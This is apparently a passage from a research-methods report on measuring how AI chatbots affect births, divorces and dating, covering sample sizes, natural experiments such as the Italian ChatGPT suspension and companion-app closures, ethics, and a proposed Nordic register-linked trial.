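Official records still include most marriages, divorces and births among participants who stop answering surveys. In Norway, where researchers have used population registers to study siblings' births, a trial could link each participant's assigned group to the registers and track these events for years without contacting participants again.

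Hamilton and colleagues had 99.95% of American birth records for 2025 by 3 February 2026. The detailed records that Myers and Hooper used for their iPhone study include the mother's age, education, marital status, earlier births and county of residence, but not whether she used a chatbot. Unless participants agree to have their chatbot use linked to their birth records, researchers can only compare whole counties, and counties where many people use AI also differ in other ways.

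Linking can fail as well. If women who divorce change their names and the researchers lose track of them, the study will miss those divorces. Registers also don't record when an unmarried couple breaks up or when a couple gives up on having a child.

### How many people would a trial need?

A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each of two groups is

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of people who would have the outcome anyway, and *d* is the change in that share that the trial is meant to detect. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no change.

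The American rate is 53.1 births per 1,000 women, so *p* is 0.0531. For a 2% change in births, *d* is 0.02 × 0.0531, or 0.00106. The formula gives about 713,000 women in each group.

| Outcome | Share who have it anyway | Relative change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth within a year | 5.3% | 2% | 713,000 |
| Birth within three years | about 16% | 2% | 212,000 |
| Divorce within a year, all married women | 1.4% | 2% | 2.8 million |
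| Divorce within a year, all married women | 1.4% | 10% | 111,000 |
| Divorce within a year, women who ask AI about leaving | 20% (invented) | 10% | 6,400 |
| Break-up within a year, unmarried couples | 30% (invented) | 10% | 3,700 |

Rarer outcomes require larger trials, so it helps a lot to study people already considering a divorce, who are more likely to get one.

The figure of 713,000 assumes that everyone in one group uses AI and nobody in the other does. If encouragement raises use by only 10 percentage points, the difference between the groups is a tenth as large. Because the formula squares *d*, the trial needs a hundred times as many women, or about 71 million in each group. The birth figures in CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) imply that the United States has only about 68 million women aged 15 to 44.

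Paying people to stop using AI would avoid the problem of weak encouragement, but at $40 a week each, keeping 713,000 women off AI for a year would cost about $1.5 billion.

A company with a billion users could easily find 713,000 women for each group. But if only 5% of them asked about having a child, and the advice changed births by 2% among those who asked, births across the whole group would change by 0.1%. Detecting a change that small would take 400 times as many women.

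### Earlier outcomes and how they mislead

Most trials will have to measure something that happens sooner or more often than a birth or a divorce. Researchers could use a dating app to count first dates, or survey couples on whether they have discussed separating or are trying for a baby. Break-ups among unmarried couples are common enough to study with a few thousand people.

An early outcome, such as discussing separation, is a good substitute for a later one, such as divorce, only if changing the first changes the second by as much as their usual relationship predicts. Suppose 30% of couples who discuss separating divorce within two years, compared with 3% of other couples. If an assistant prompts 100 more couples to have that discussion, a researcher relying on these rates would expect 27 extra divorces. But these couples may be happier than those who raise the subject unprompted, and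 perhaps the discussion will lead to only 5 extra divorces. An assistant could even prevent divorces by getting couples to talk about their problems earlier.

People's plans can be even more misleading. After the pope's visit to Brazil, the share of women intending to use contraception fell by more than 40%, but births rose by only 1.6%. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found a change in people's satisfaction with their social lives but not in the time they spent with others.

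A break-up may lead to more births rather than fewer. If an assistant persuades a 29-year-old woman to leave a boyfriend who doesn't want children, that counts as an additional break-up, but she may be more likely to become a mother.

Researchers can check an early outcome by following part of the sample in the registers for several years and comparing the treatment's actual effect on births or divorces with the effect the early outcome predicted. A correlation between the early outcome and later births or divorces is not enough, because the discussions or break-ups that the treatment causes may differ from the usual ones.

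### Natural experiments so far

New AI models usually reach a whole country at once, but governments and companies have sometimes taken AI away more unevenly.

| Event | Date | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | From 31 March 2023 | Italy and nearby countries |
| Replika's removal of erotic chat | February 2023, partly reversed on 24 March | Users who signed up just before and just after 1 February |
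| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | By 25 November 2025 | Users under and over 18 |
| OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | Its regular users and users of other models |
| Closure of companion features in China | From 15 July 2026 | Users of apps that closed them at different times |

#### Italy

Economists have already used the Italian suspension to study programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, report that for Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing software fell by about half in the first two working days of the suspension and then recovered. Their other measures of output did not fall significantly, and neither did releases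 by developers who listed no organisation.

Many Italians bypassed the block. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply, as did use of the anonymous browsing network Tor.

Italy suspended ChatGPT for about four weeks, when the product was only four months old. Any effect on conceptions would have appeared in births around the turn of the year. Italy has roughly 30,000 births a month, and chance can move that number up or down by about 1%. If 5% of couples had relied on ChatGPT, and losing it had changed their conceptions by 10%, births would have changed by only 0.5%. The suspension is therefore of almost no use for studying family decisions, because an effect of that size could not be distinguished from chance.

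#### Replika

Replika's change is more relevant, because roughly half of its users were in romantic relationships with their chatbots, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in an online community before and after the change and found signs of grief and worse mental health, but did not study whether users began dating people instead.

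On 24 March, Replika restored erotic roleplay, but only for people who had signed up before 1 February (Inquirer, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*). The company announced the cut-off weeks after that date, so nobody could have timed their sign-up to qualify. People who joined on 31 January should therefore be much like those who joined on 1 February, except that only the earlier group could get erotic roleplay back.

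The comparison works best for people who joined before the order on 3 February, since later users signed up for a different product. That leaves only two days of sign-ups after the cut-off. If 5,000 people joined each day (an invented figure), researchers could compare 10,000 people on each side of the cut-off. They could detect a difference of about 1.8 percentage points in the share who had a human partner, assuming about 30% had one anyway.

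But if only a tenth of those people were still using Replika in late March, the feature would have to change those users' chance of having a partner by 18 percentage points for the effect to show up. The study might still be worth trying if the company shared its sign-up records.

#### Character.AI

Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and to limit it to two hours a day until then. The ban affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

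Comparing users just under 18 with those just over 18 would capture only a short loss of access, since a user who turned 18 in early December lost it for only a week or two. Sixteen-year-olds lost access for much longer, but they date less than adults for reasons unrelated to chatbots. To account for this, researchers could compare how dating changed in each age group with how it had changed in earlier years. Some minors keep using chatbots by lying about their age or switching to another app.

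Researchers could use the ban to study teenage dating, but not births. According to the CDC, 11.7 in every 1,000 American women aged 15 to 19 gave birth in 2025, so a study would need about 3.4 million people in each group to detect a 2% change in that rate. Character.AI had only about two million users under 18.

#### Retired models and outages

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, brought it back after some paying users complained, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That would still be a million people if ChatGPT had a billion users, but they had chosen to stay with an older model, often because they liked its warmth. This makes people who had moved to newer models a poor comparison group.

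*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines how GPT-4o's users described its loss in public posts. Those who felt the loss most strongly were probably the most likely to post, and a post doesn't show what happened to the person's love life.

A few hours without ChatGPT won't decide whether a couple stays together, but outages could help show whom people would otherwise ask for advice, because nobody chooses when they occur. If users who had been discussing a relationship called a friend more often during an outage, the assistant was probably replacing some of those calls, but probably not if they just waited or opened Gemini.

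#### China's companion apps

The closures in China involved far more people. ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), but the company has not said how many had companions. One student had talked to her companion for more than five hours a day. If companion chatbots replace dating, some users like her should date more after the closures.

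Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature on 15 July, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to another app before it deleted them. Researchers might compare the two apps' users over those three months. However, Sixth Tone describes the delay as time for moving characters, so Doubao's users may not have been able to keep chatting as before. Three months is also a very short time to find a partner, let alone marry.

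Many users looked for replacements. Fortune reports that some uploaded their chat histories to other apps, and Sixth Tone describes a woman who paid for a new copy of a chatbot based on her former boyfriend. A comparison would therefore measure the effect of losing a particular companion and miss much of the effect of having any companion at all.

Of these events, the Chinese closures are the most likely to reveal an effect on dating, provided ByteDance and Alibaba let researchers survey former users. Most babies conceived after 15 July 2026 will be born in April 2027 or later, so the 2026 birth figures can't show any effect of the closures.

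### Effects on people outside the trial

Trials usually assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone in the comparison group. Divorce, dating and births all make this assumption doubtful.

Suppose an assistant directly causes 100 extra divorces in the treated group, and these lead to 16 more among friends, 8 in the treated group and 8 in the comparison group. The treated group then has 108 extra divorces and the comparison group has 8. The difference between the groups is 100, although the assistant has caused 116 divorces.

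A trial can also overstate the effect of chatbots on marriage, because single people compete for partners. In a hypothetical town with 100 single men, 20 would marry in a year without chatbots. A trial gives chatbot partners to 50 of the men, and only 8 of them marry. The other 50 now have fewer rivals, so 12 of them marry. Comparing the two groups suggests that chatbots cut marriages by a third, but the total is still 20.

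Researchers can reduce both problems by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, because most friends and possible partners live nearby. They would need many more people, since residents of the same town tend to resemble each other. If *m* people live in each town and ρ measures how alike they are, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 10,000 women per town and a ρ of 0.0005, the factor is about 6. The trial that needed 713,000 women in each group would then need about 4.3 million in each group, or 430 towns.

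For advice about marriage, the most important precaution is simpler. Husbands and wives should be in the same group.

### Results that arrive after the model has gone

A couple who decide to have a baby may take months to conceive, and the birth comes about nine months after that. Divorce is often slower, because many countries require a period of separation and the couple may have to settle who gets the house or the children. Researchers then need several more years to find out whether the births or divorces were extra or would have happened later anyway.

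A five-year study of one AI model's advice would describe a product that nobody could use any more, because models don't last that long. OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that Luettgau and colleagues tested in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later. It retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It makes more sense to test a feature that can carry over from one model to the next, such as asking for the other spouse's side of a quarrel.

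### Consent, privacy and access

No ethics committee should approve a trial that randomly assigns people to be told to leave their spouses. Luettgau and colleagues write that even varying the stakes of the advice in their trial would have been ethically very challenging. A trial comparing two reasonable versions of an assistant is easier to justify when nobody knows which is better for users. If someone describes violence or fear at home, every version should give the same help.

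Companies often test new features without asking each user, but a test that might affect a divorce needs explicit consent. Asking for consent could bias the results, because people who agree may trust AI more than others do, and knowing the study's purpose could change how they respond. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the AI's advice with caution, which was sensible but may have weakened its influence. If a wife joins a trial, the result may affect her husband as much as her, although he hasn't consented.

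The company can send a national statistics office a coded identifier for each participant, with their trial group and the date of the question. The office adds events from the register and removes the identifiers, and the researchers never see names or chats. This avoids combining people's names and divorce records with their private doubts about their marriages, because such a file would be dangerous if it leaked.

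Outside researchers have few ways to make a company cooperate. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and a chatbot may not clearly count as either a platform or a search engine. The article gives access to existing data, so researchers can't use it to make a company run a trial.

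Users can often download their own data and share them with researchers. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey agreed to share records of how much they used ChatGPT. Researchers don't need the company's permission to use data donated this way, but the people who donate may not be typical.

### A feasible study

One realistic study of advice about leaving a partner would take place in the Nordic countries, where population registers record addresses as well as marriages, divorces and births. A company with a popular assistant would invite adults who live with a partner to take part. The invitation would say that the study concerns advice on personal life, that participants may get different versions of the assistant and that researchers will use register data for five years.

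The company would randomly assign households to three groups before anyone asked for advice. The first group would get the ordinary assistant. In the second, the assistant would ask about the partner's point of view before advising. In the third, it would decline to advise on whether to leave and would instead give details of local counselling services. The versions would be identical on all other subjects.

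When a participant first asked about leaving their partner, the assistant would ask how likely they thought they were to leave within a year. Researchers could then analyse people leaning towards leaving separately from those leaning towards staying, so that opposite effects in the two groups didn't cancel out in the overall result. Two weeks later, participants would answer a short survey about whom else they had talked to and whether they had used another chatbot.

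The main outcome would be whether the couple lived at different addresses a year after the question. Addresses come from the register, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer. This measure also covers unmarried couples and picks up a separation sooner than divorce would. An independent committee would check the results as they came in and could stop the trial if one version seemed to be doing harm.

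If 20% of couples would separate anyway, 1,600 people in each of the three groups, or 4,800 in total, would be enough to detect a difference of 4 percentage points between any two groups. All 4,800 must be people who ask about leaving. If 5% of participants ask within a year, the study needs 96,000 participants, and if one person in 20 accepts the invitation, the company has to invite about 1.9 million. If 30% of the third group took their question to a rival chatbot, a true difference of 4 points would shrink to 2.8, and each group would need to be about twice as large.

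Suppose that after a year, 24% of couples in the ordinary group live apart, compared with 20% in the group that got no advice on whether to leave. The effect is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.9. If all the extra separations end in divorce, 30% of married women use AI, and 5% of those users ask about leaving, the assistant would add 0.6 divorces per 1,000 married women a year nationally, with a range of about 0.2 to 1.0. The researchers would then follow the registers until the fifth year. If the two groups had equal numbers of separations by then, the assistant would only have made separations happen sooner.
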